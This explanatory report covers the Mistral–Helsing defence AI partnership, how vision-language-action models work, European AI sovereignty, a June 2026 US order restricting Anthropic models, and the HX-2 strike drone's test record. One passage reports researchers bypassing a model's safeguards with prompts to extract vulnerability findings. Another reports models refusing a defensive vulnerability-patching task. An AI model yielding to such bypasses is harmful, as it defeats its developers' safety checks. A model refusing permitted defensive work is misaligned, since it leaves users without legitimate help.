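# The Mistral–Helsing partnership and the European debate over commercial AI in defence

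## What Mistral and Helsing agreed to build

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Helsing is a German defence company that makes military software and, more recently, armed drones. On 10 February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, they announced that they would jointly develop AI systems for the defence of Europe. Their agreement is relevant to a wider European debate about commercial AI in defence, which concerns whether Europe needs military AI under its own control, whether such AI is reliable enough for targeting and intelligence, and who sets the limits on its use.

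### The two companies

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, after working for large American technology companies. Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company had 1,000 staff and a valuation of €12 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Mistral's main products are foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. It is best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of that month. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported a release on 29 October.

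Gundbert Scherf, Niklas Köhler and Torsten Reil founded Helsing in Munich in 2021, two years before Mistral was founded, and the company has supported Ukraine's war effort since November 2022. Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) lists more than 900 staff and products ranging from electronic-warfare software to an underwater glider and a strike drone. Helsing had only recently expanded from software into drones when it made the deal with Mistral, according to *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence* (Sraders, 2025), which put Helsing's valuation at €4.95 billion and Mistral's at €5.8 billion. In June 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported that Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing's combat-cloud software. The following month, Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, according to *Defense technology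 startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

The companies also share investors, according to Mezha's *European AI startups Mistral and Helsing sign a defense cooperation agreement* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Two American venture firms, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, appear both on Helsing's fact sheet and in the list of Mistral's backers in Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Both lists date from September 2025, seven months after the deal, and neither shows that the investors helped arrange it.

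### What the announcement contains

According to the press release (Helsing, 2025), the joint work would focus on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and a written or spoken instruction and output actions for a machine. The companies promised that with these models, "defence platforms" would understand their environment, communicate naturally with their operators and allow faster, more reliable decisions. A platform is whatever carries the equipment, such as a drone, vehicle or aircraft. Helsing would contribute its experience with strike drones in Ukraine and with electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet, and Mistral would contribute its generative models.

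The companies disclosed little beyond that. They gave no price, customer or timetable, and described no test that the models would have to pass. They specified neither a baseline for speed nor the tasks that must be done reliably, so an outsider has nothing to measure the partnership against. The release does not use the word "targeting", although it cites strike drones among Helsing's credentials. Mezha notes that the companies gave no further information about the weapons systems they would work on.

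Cranny-Evans (2025), in *Mistral and Helsing have partnered to develop vision-language-action AI*, pointed out that the release does not explain how the partnership will function, so the trade press had to guess at its purpose. He thought the partners were trying to improve communication in human-machine teaming, a known difficulty because an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside a crewed one has to exchange information with the pilot in a form the pilot can use. He quoted Google's Gemini chatbot for a definition of a VLA, which suggests the term was still unfamiliar.

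### How a vision-language-action model works

A VLA is usually built from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. Such models process tokens, which Mensch described to the French deputies as numbers between 0 and 65,000. He said one token may stand for a few letters of a word, a digit, a few pixels of an image or a very short sound.

*M2Tok* (2026) describes a robot system that combines text, images and joint positions in one sequence of tokens. The language model's ordinary tokenizer converts the instruction into tokens. The system divides each camera frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which gives 256 image tokens, and sorts the current position of each joint into one of 256 bins, which gives one token per joint. The language model processes the whole sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, but the predicted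 tokens represent movements.

An output stage then converts these action tokens back into continuous motion. In the simplest method, each token encodes one value, so a machine with D directions of movement that plans H moments ahead needs D × H tokens (*TOAST*, 2026).

The model learns to connect images and words to movement from demonstrations. Someone performs the task, or steers a robot through it, while a recorder stores the images and movements. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the recorded movement, given the images and the instruction. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) combines robot demonstrations with demonstrations people filmed from their own point of view. A humanoid has many parts to move, and each action sequence in that system takes 208 tokens.

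For a simpler example, suppose a camera mount on a roof can pan from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Its designer divides this 60-degree range into 256 steps of about 0.23 degrees, numbered 0 to 255. The mount is pointing straight ahead, at step 128, when the operator types "follow the white van". The van is parked 12 degrees to the right. The model receives 256 image tokens, a few tokens for the instruction and one for the mount's current angle. If it plans eight moments ahead, it outputs eight numbers, for instance 134, 141, 147, 154, 160, 166, 173 and 179. Step 179 is within a tenth of a degree of the van. The motor turns the camera, and the model repeats the process with a new picture, so the numbers change when the van drives off.

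The steps limit precision. One step moves the centre of the picture by about 40 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres, and by about four metres, or twice the width of a van, at a kilometre. The remedy is either to use finer steps or to do without them. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), early VLAs divided movements into steps, whereas more recent ones add a second network, an "action expert", that refines random noise into a continuous movement. *SA-VLA* (2026) also describes both kinds of output stage. Mistral and Helsing have not said which they would use.

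A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports has much the same machinery as a VLA up to the last stage, but it outputs text, which somebody normally reads before anything happens. A wrong token from a VLA causes a wrong movement unless another part of the system stops it. Developers train a narrow image recogniser on a fixed list of categories, and it returns a label and a position ("van, 12 degrees right") for separate control software to use. If the operator wants the van with a ladder on its roof, and ladders were not on the list, the recogniser needs new training. A VLA may not need it, because its language model has already learned from other data what a ladder is. This flexibility makes testing harder, because an examiner can check twenty categories one by one but not every sentence an operator might type. And if two white vans are in view, the operator cannot tell from the number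 179 why the camera turned to this one.

To communicate naturally with operators, as the companies promised, the model would have to produce words as well as movements. This looks technically feasible. The humanoid system was made by adding action tokens to the vocabulary of an existing vision-language model, the Chinese Qwen3-VL, and a developer could in principle train one model to produce both kinds of output. Mistral would plausibly supply the vision-language model, and Helsing the machines and the recordings of how they move, though the release does not give this detail.

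### Human in the loop, human on the loop

None of this determines who makes the decisions when the machine is a weapon. Debate on that question often distinguishes between a human in the loop, who must approve a strike before it happens, and a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene while the weapon proceeds by itself. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, because they are distracted or the radio link has failed. The strike then goes ahead unless the weapon needed their approval.

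Much of the argument concerns loitering munitions such as Helsing's HX-2, which are armed drones that can stay over an area before diving onto a target and destroying themselves. A VLA in such a drone might steer only the camera and leave the attack to an operator, or it might fly the whole mission. The point at which a person gives approval depends on the system that engineers build around the model. The press release's phrase "human-AI collaboration on the battlefield" could describe either arrangement.

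Helsing has since described one product in terms close to a human in the loop. Clarity, a software platform launched on 11 November 2026, searches sensor data, open sources and written reports for military assets and positions. According to the company's account in Stanciuc (2026), *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*, an operator must check the evidence, choose the target and approve the hand-off before anything passes to a weapon. Approving the hand-off amounts to approving a strike only if the weapon cannot switch targets afterwards. Clarity also records each decision under the name of the person who made it. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, considers such a record useful when something goes wrong, but asks how much of the responsibility will then stay with the operator. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force uses the platform yet.

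### What has become public since

Almost 22 months after the announcement, there appears to be no public joint model, demonstration or contract. The companies may still have built something, since armed forces keep much of this work secret. But without a known joint system, test results and combat reports about Helsing's drones are not evidence about Mistral's models.

The only later document about the partnership is a customer page on Mistral's website, *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), dated 24 April. In one paragraph, it repeats the substance of the press release issued fourteen months earlier, adding no product, user or result. When Mensch testified three weeks later, he discussed Mistral's work with the French armed forces ministry and France's allies, as well as AI in drones, but did not name Helsing.

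Headlines on Helsing's *Latest News* page for the first half of 2026 include joint projects with the German companies HENSOLDT and OHB, and its headlines from autumn 2025 add Kongsberg of Norway and ARX Robotics. None of these headlines mentions Mistral. The most telling case is Area 9, the research division that Helsing presented in June 2026. Its next area of focus is robotics, and its head is Antoine Bordes, who spoke for Helsing about robotics in the 2025 press release. If the companies were developing a VLA in the open, one would expect to see it there. Yet Chomsky reports in *Helsing unveils Area 9 research division and launches RX-1 robotics platform* that the first partners for the division's new research robot, the RX-1, are ETH Zurich and the French institute INRIA.

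Mistral has published a model close to a VLA, called Robostral Navigate, though the company does not use the term. Reuters' *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* (2026) describes it as part of a move into factories, warehouses and industrial automation. The model receives images from a single ordinary camera and an instruction, such as to leave a lobby, walk down a corridor and stop at a certain shelf. It then marks the point in the image where the robot should go next, or gives a distance and a turn if that point is out of view. Mistral trained it entirely in simulation, on about 400,000 routes through 6,000 scenes, and then improved it by trial and error.

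Mistral's *Introducing Robostral Navigate* reports that the model succeeded in 76.6% of attempts on a standard benchmark, in environments that were not part of its training. Mistral built the model in-house, lists manufacturing, delivery, logistics and hospitality as applications, and mentions neither Helsing nor defence, though a military use is easy to imagine because the model also runs on flying robots.

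Mistral has meanwhile taken on military work with others, including Airbus (2026). One of these projects is closer to the 2025 plan than anything Mistral has shown with Helsing. According to FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce in Singapore, Mistral and the country's defence technology agency are to explore vision-language models that let drones navigate by themselves using visual input and plain-language instructions.

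## The case for military AI under European control, and its limits

Mistral presents its work for armed forces as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or region can run, inspect and keep using without permission from a foreign supplier or government. Arthur Mensch argued for sovereign AI at length in his testimony of 12 May 2026 to the French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependencies.

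### Mensch's argument

Mensch told the deputies that AI is already at the heart of the armed forces' operations centres, where it supports battlefield decisions and intelligence work. A country that cannot make this technology has to import it, and an exporter can refuse. In the Assemblée nationale transcript, he adds that this risk is not theoretical, but he does not name an army that a supplier has cut off. The French Ministère des Armées' press kit for the Paris summit, *L’IA enjeux de défense*, gives some support to his first point. It counts more than 400 uses of AI in the ministry, but they range from simple ideas to systems already in service.

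Mensch also argued that dependence is hard to undo. His example was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. He said France could not contemplate letting Mythos scan the army's code, because dependence of this kind is "irrémédiable" (beyond remedy). He did not say why, but a plausible reason is that the supplier would still know where the flaws were after the ministry had switched to another. *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) reports the remark as a warning about foreign models in the armed forces generally, which is broader than what the transcript records.

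He described a slower kind of lock-in for the wider economy. He argued that American firms can invest ahead of demand, take up France's surplus electricity for their data centres, and raise prices once Europeans have no alternative. He said that in two years it would be too late to start.

On deterrence, Mensch said, without giving figures, that the Russian army makes massive use of AI in drones and that a country without AI-enabled countermeasures cannot deter it. He concluded that Europe needs AI in autonomous systems and must master the technology from end to end. However, a French brigade could deter an attack just as well with American counter-drone software, provided it kept working. Deterrence is therefore a reason to have military AI, but it is a reason to have European AI only if there is a real danger that foreign suppliers would withhold theirs.

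Mensch treats sovereignty as bargaining power. A Europe that makes and exports some of its digital services can negotiate in a dispute, whereas one that imports them all has nothing to withhold. Asked whether Europe could compete without depending on outside suppliers, he answered, "Obviously not". His aim is more modest than self-sufficiency and more attainable, because it requires only a credible alternative to outside suppliers.

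The French government, which buys this technology, holds a similar view. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, citing the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity shock by 2030 (Ministère des Armées, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). The wording resembles Article 346 of the EU's main treaty, which lets member states depart from ordinary market rules when they buy arms, so the decision may help the ministry favour French suppliers.

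### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

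At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to block access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

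On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations but kept the controls in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

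The US Commerce Department's June letter was hard to predict from its earlier guidance. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, is not an export. Companies relied on three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The letter nonetheless treated remote access to a model as an export and required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, arguing that it exceeds the government's powers.

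Mensch told Nolan that the episode was "a validation" of what Mistral had been telling its customers. He is right on the central point. Washington cut its allies off from a hosted American model within hours, on a legal theory it had not used before and with little explanation. American organisations also regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to international partners, which fits his argument.

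The episode is weaker evidence of a military danger. The order did not single out Europe or its armed forces, and it lasted less than three weeks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days, too short a time for any headquarters to come to rely on them, and older Claude models remained as a fallback. None of the accounts mentions a military system that stopped working. A longer ban on a model that an army had used for two years would be a much harder test, but no such ban has happened yet.

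If a European headquarters had switched to Fable 5 for its intelligence summaries on the day the model was released, its analysts would have found the service unavailable on the morning of Saturday 13 June. If they had used a downloaded model on their own servers, the letter from Washington would not have affected them that day.

### What the buyers control

That example depends on two kinds of control. The first is possession of the model's weights, which lets the holder keep running the model after the supplier has left. The second is hosting, which means operating the machines that run the model and deciding who can switch it off or read the data passing through it.

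Control of hardware is a separate matter and concerns who can supply the chips in those machines. Control of source code is also separate. Source code is the text of ordinary software, which an owner can read and change line by line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A ministry with a copy of a model can test it and train it further, but it cannot look up why the model gave a particular answer.

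France has gone furthest on model weights and hosting, through its work with Mistral. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company in March 2025, according to a Ministère des Armées release. Army Recognition reported that the ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. The agreement allows the armed forces and affiliated bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, to use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

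According to Marchandon's Reuters report on the award, Mistral said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models (train them further) on defence data for military tasks. An order like the one of 12 June could not switch off a system running there. The system's value after the third year depends on whether the ministry may keep running the fine-tuned copies if it does not renew.

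The agreement is a purchasing arrangement, so it does not show how much the forces use what they buy. Mistral (2026) says it works with AMIAD on research into multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), robotics, automation and embedded systems, and on industrialising "key products" for French defence, which it does not name.

The aircraft maker Airbus signed its agreement with Mistral on 28 May 2026, two weeks after the hearing. It is buying licences for Mistral's full range of products, which it can run on its own premises or in clouds it trusts. It also gains access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over what they build next. Airbus names two modest defence uses, help with cyber investigations and a coding assistant, both on its own secure machines. Airbus and Mistral are only exploring object recognition on board aircraft and spacecraft, which is closer to what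 Mistral and Helsing promised in 2025.

Helsing's best example of European control concerns ordinary software. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), a text from the German procurement office's press centre published on 4 November, announced that the office had received the source code of MissionOSBw. Helsing is developing this system with other German companies to link uncrewed combat aircraft, sensors and mission modules. The German state may use, adapt and develop the code for future weapons without going back to Helsing. According to The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026), Germany needed such a national project because the joint Franco-German fighter jet project had collapsed.

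The project has a budget of more than €220 million, which also pays for two experimental uncrewed aircraft and two ground stations. Press reports in June gave a figure of €580 million, which may have covered a larger programme. Parliament's budget committee approved the project only in July, so the code is probably an early version. The office says development and trials will continue.

MissionOSBw is a common base into which companies plug modules, such as radar processing or autonomy functions. Holding the base's code does not give the state the code of every module or the weights of any AI model inside one. If Helsing or a competitor later supplies a closed autonomy module, Germany can replace it more easily than before, but may not be able to inspect it.

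| Arrangement | Weights | Hosting | Chips | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Mistral | Mistral's models run on state machines | State | Not covered | None announced |
| Airbus and Mistral | Under licence | Airbus or a cloud it trusts | Not covered | None announced |
| Germany and Helsing | None announced | State can run the software itself | Not covered | State holds the common base |

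### American chips and stronger American models

The most obvious objection to the sovereignty claim is that the column for chips is empty. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 processors from the American company NVIDIA. Nolan points out that Mistral also relies to some extent on American cloud infrastructure and has recently expanded a partnership with Microsoft. The Commerce Department would not need a new legal theory to restrict sales of physical chips, since it has restricted sales of advanced ones to China for years.

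However, a provider can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, while chips that are already installed keep working even if the supplier refuses to sell more. The refusal affects the owner only when it needs spare parts or the next generation. That gives a government years to negotiate or find another supplier, and here Mensch's idea of leverage makes sense. He mentioned to the deputies that Mistral works for ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines makers of the most advanced chips need. He did not present ASML as a threat to hold over Washington, but his argument requires assets of this kind.

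The cloud problem is easier to solve. Mistral offers a European deployment of Large 4 that it operates itself under European law, as well as deployments elsewhere, so a customer's independence depends on which it chooses. A customer can also download the weights and run the model itself. The model's trillion parameters take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so running it requires a server with several high-end processors, which would fit in an army headquarters but not on a small drone.

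Another concern is the quality of Mistral's models. In August 2026, Nolan judged that they could not compete with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or with some Chinese ones. Large 4 came out two months later and narrowed the gap unevenly. In a blind test that Mistral ran with the company Surge AI, professional annotators rated code quality from one to five. Large 4 averaged 3.74, ahead of three Chinese models at 3.40 to 3.60 but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. The test did not include Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

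Mistral looks stronger in cybersecurity. Large 4 ranks among the top five models on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. On one of the index's tests, in which the model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82%, higher than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which model is more capable, but it matters to a defender who needs the work done. It also shows that a model can refuse work without any government being involved, because the developer builds the refusal into it.

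Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the job. A slightly weaker model can probably summarise patrol reports well enough. But when attackers and defenders are searching the same software for flaws, the side with the better model may find them first, so an army that accepts a weaker model to keep control takes a real risk. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability credited to Mythos. Anthropic's account lends this a little support, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the flaws described in the Amazon report. But Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it had its own reasons for playing down the Amazon report.

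Mensch has a commercial interest in what he recommends. He asked the deputies to steer public spending, including defence spending, towards research and development in Europe, and his head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, supported a European preference in public purchasing. He estimated that public bodies account for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones for 10%. He gave no share for defence, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company stands to gain from military orders. He put revenue from outside Europe at about 25%, whereas Nolan reports around 40%.

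His economic figures also need care. Early in the hearing he said that Europe would soon spend a tenth of its payroll on AI, or about €1 trillion a year. Later he put the revenue at stake at about €8 trillion, which would be about four-fifths of the payroll by his earlier figures. The military argument does not depend on these figures, and its best evidence came from the US government, which had no interest in Mistral's sales.

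Control over these systems may be national rather than European. France runs Mistral's models on French machines, and Germany holds the code of a German system. Mensch testified that export controls apply to Mistral's work with France's allies because the technology has both civilian and military uses. The French government could therefore block Mistral's work with Singapore, which is exploring drone navigation with the company.

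## What Helsing says about AI in targeting, and what tests have shown

Even if Germany holds Helsing's source code, it might not know how reliable the company's weapons are or how far their software may act alone. Helsing has publicly committed to choosing which democracies it supplies and to having people decide whether to strike.

### Helsing's stated limits

Helsing says on its ethics page that it has quantitative and qualitative guidelines for judging possible customer countries, but does not publish them there. Antoine Bordes, its chief scientist, described the choice more loosely to students in June 2026, saying that Helsing develops its technology with France, Germany and the United Kingdom and trusts those three and their allies, but reserves the right to choose. École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026) also records his view that AI is only an aid and that the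 decision to open fire "must remain in human hands".

Gundbert Scherf, Helsing's co-chief executive, went further in an interview with Der Spiegel. "No machine in our system makes any decision," he said, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*. He described AI as a way to spare soldiers from checking footage frame by frame. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) quotes an October 2025 prediction by his co-chief executive, Torsten Reil, that Europe would overtake the United States in deploying "real AI-enabled autonomous systems". The two statements are compatible only if finding a target, proposing it and flying the attack do not count as decisions.

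At a press day in July 2025, Helsing vice-president Simon Brünjes said a person must approve each attack, and a drone that loses contact aborts and returns to the last point where it had a signal, according to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025). He had seen targets in Ukraine close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and wanted a person to decide in such places. But he added that Helsing could technically remove the person, and that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because the side that held back might lose. Human approval is therefore a policy, and his remarks suggest it might change in such a war. Germany is buying the HX-2 with such a war in mind, and its brigade in Lithuania will get the drone first.

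Helsing also concedes that a person's approval can be a weak check. Its ethics page lists mental workload, fatigue, interface design and the AI's apparent reliability as factors that affect how well someone scrutinises it. An operator who has repeatedly seen the software get it right has little reason to check its next proposal closely.

### One mission, described as both "in" and "on" the loop

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a reporter's visit in March 2026 to a Ukrainian crew flying the HX-2 near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. A pilot and a navigator worked on laptops in a shelter. The crew normally flies the drone towards a target that a reconnaissance team has found, but its commander said the HX-2 can also identify targets independently. Once the pilot confirms the software's choice, the drone flies on by itself. The commander said the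 software cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

The German trade outlet hartpunkt describes a similar sequence in an article that UAS Vision republished as *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. The drone receives coordinates and a short description, such as a tank in position, flies to the area and looks for a match. Once the operator confirms the match, the drone attacks. The article calls this an operator "on the loop". An earlier hartpunkt article, republished as Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, called Helsing's approach "human-in-the-loop". MilitaryLeak's *German Armed Forces Embraces Autonomous Strike with AI-Powered HX-2 Loitering Munitions* (2025) uses "in or on the loop".

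The HX-2 is a human-in-the-loop weapon until the pilot confirms the target, after which the pilot can at best supervise. If the pilot confirms a truck as the target from two kilometres away, the drone takes about half a minute to reach it at its top speed of 220 km/h. A civilian car could pull up beside the truck in that time. Neither DW nor UAS Vision describes a command for calling off the attack.

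Accounts also differ on what the drone does when it loses its radio link. Brünjes said it aborts, but in December 2024 Janes inferred from company information that it could still search for, identify and engage targets. Calibre Defence describes a tracking function that completes the hit even if the link fails during the final approach. The accounts would be consistent if the drone aborted when it lost the link before confirmation and continued when it lost it afterwards, but none of them includes such a rule.

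### The record in Ukraine

When Helsing (2024) unveiled the HX-2, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" from the on-board AI. Calibre Defence lists three functions of this AI. Software compares images from a downward-facing camera with a stored map, so the drone can navigate without satellite signals. Tracking software keeps the drone on its target during the final approach. Target recognition detects and classifies objects.

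On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation from two months earlier. According to the presentation, only 25% of HX-2s had launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, and AI components for all three functions were supposed to be on board but were missing. In retelling the article, Espreso writes that the drones did not have every feature installed, whereas Kyiv Post writes that they lacked all the necessary components. Kutielieva and Balachuk recount in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that people familiar with the drones also told Bloomberg that jamming cut the links to operators.

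Helsing replied that it did not know of the presentation, disputed the launch failures and called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. In a statement the same day, Helsing (2026) added that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use, that the unit which tested it had requested over 1,000 more, and that the drone had hit close to 100% of its targets in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* described the request as an order for more than 1,000. The company's written statement does not mention the AI components.

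Ukraine may have chosen to do without one of the missing features, automatic target recognition. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Brünjes said in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens. That would not explain why the navigation or final guidance was missing, since neither selects targets. By March, the crew near Pokrovsk described a drone that could identify targets, so the policy or the software had probably changed.

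Die Welt then reported a hit rate of 35.7%, citing a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* and Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* both give the underlying count as five successes in 14 uses.

Fourteen uses are too few to establish a rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a range from a small count, gives a range of about 16% to 61% for the true rate at the 95% confidence level. A drone with a true hit rate of 60% would score five or fewer hits in 14 uses about one time in 17. The calculation also treats the flights as independent. If they shared a crew, a faulty batch or a week of bad weather, they provide less information than 14 independent flights would. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with a front-line hit rate near 100%.

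Defence officials and company representatives replied that the figures came from an earlier configuration and that upgrades would raise them. This is plausible, because Helsing keeps changing the drone. But the same argument weakens the evidence the company prefers to cite, because the near-perfect scores it cited in January also came from earlier tests.

DW's reporting shows that the hit rate depends on whether one counts missions or launch attempts. On the first attempt, with a DW reporter present, the motor failed to start and the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. The second launch worked, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On the next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck, and it later showed DW a video filmed by a reconnaissance drone. That is one hit in two missions, or one in three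 launch attempts.

Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, which was more cautious than its January statement. It did not answer a question about the current hit rate. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, was willing to keep using the drone. He said Helsing's older HF-1 had also started badly but, after improvements, had hit more than half its targets in the area.

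The drone did better in a later American and British exercise in Lithuania in April and May 2026, hitting 15 of 17 targets under jamming, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. The same calculation gives a range of about 66% to 97%, which does not overlap with the range from Ukraine, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Either an improved drone or an easier setting could explain it. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* that a Helsing representative confirmed the successful trial.

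Frontline soldiers from Ukraine's 59th Brigade reported that about 80% of launched HX-2 drones hit their targets. This figure excludes drones that never left the catapult. It comes from a Ukrainian state media film, summarised in draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*.

### What Germany has bought and tested

The reports from Ukraine did not stop the German purchase. Parliament's defence rapporteurs saw no risk to it in January, according to Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026), and on 25 February the budget committee approved €268 million each for the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival drone from the German company Stark. Further purchases depend on technical maturity and lawmakers' consent, according to C4ISRNet's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). The committee capped each contract at €1 billion, and any spending above that needs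 a new vote, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).

The strongest condition is that the armed forces may buy series-produced drones only after the system passes qualification, the full set of checks the military requires before use. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) says firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for that process. The contracts also contain termination criteria, according to *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), published by CPM Defence Network and written by the German military's procurement press office.

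In the week of 9 November 2026, the HX-2 passed live-fire trials, key parts of which took place at the military's test centre in Meppen. Höller (2026) notes in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office did not disclose how many drones it fired or how many hit. The number fired matters even if every shot hit, because a drone with a true hit rate of 74% has about a one-in-twenty chance of hitting with ten shots out of ten.

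The trials covered the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead. They bear directly on whether the HX-2 can destroy a tank, but much less on the catapults, radio links and target recognition that drew complaints from Ukraine. The military may still test these during qualification, which is ongoing. It plans first deliveries before the end of 2026 and expects to begin equipping the brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

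### Which failures belong to the AI

Most of the failures reported in Ukraine had causes other than the AI's target recognition. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult for the failed launches. Militarnyi, citing Die Welt, lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and rigid touch controls. Defence24 adds a fixed camera without zoom, which forced operators to fly dangerously close to identify anything. Poor cameras and links also weaken human control, since a pilot who approves a strike from a shaky, distant picture cannot check much.

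Jamming is harder to classify. It disrupts the radio link, which is not AI, but Helsing sold the on-board AI as the remedy. If the drones lacked the navigation and guidance software, losses to jamming do not test whether it works. The aborted flight in March may be closer to an AI failure, because a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with a map could get lost above cloud. DW does not give the cause.

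Helsing uses AI for only some of its strike drones' functions. Its chief technology officer, Robert Fink, told a discussion in Munich that conventional control software flies the drones and works well, according to Class (2026), in *Physical AI with Helsing*. Navigation combines older methods with AI. Target acquisition relies on AI, and Class, an investor at the venture firm Earlybird, calls its performance in fog and rain "obviously superhuman" but gives no error rate.

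That missing figure is central to the debate about targeting. A hit rate measures how often the drone reaches the target the operator approved, even if that target is the wrong vehicle. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road behind the front and 20 of them are military. Software that recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military would propose 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones as targets. Coordinates from a reconnaissance team improve these odds by narrowing the search. The outcome still depends on how many of the misidentified civilian vehicles the operator rejects, and there appears to be no public test of that for the HX-2.

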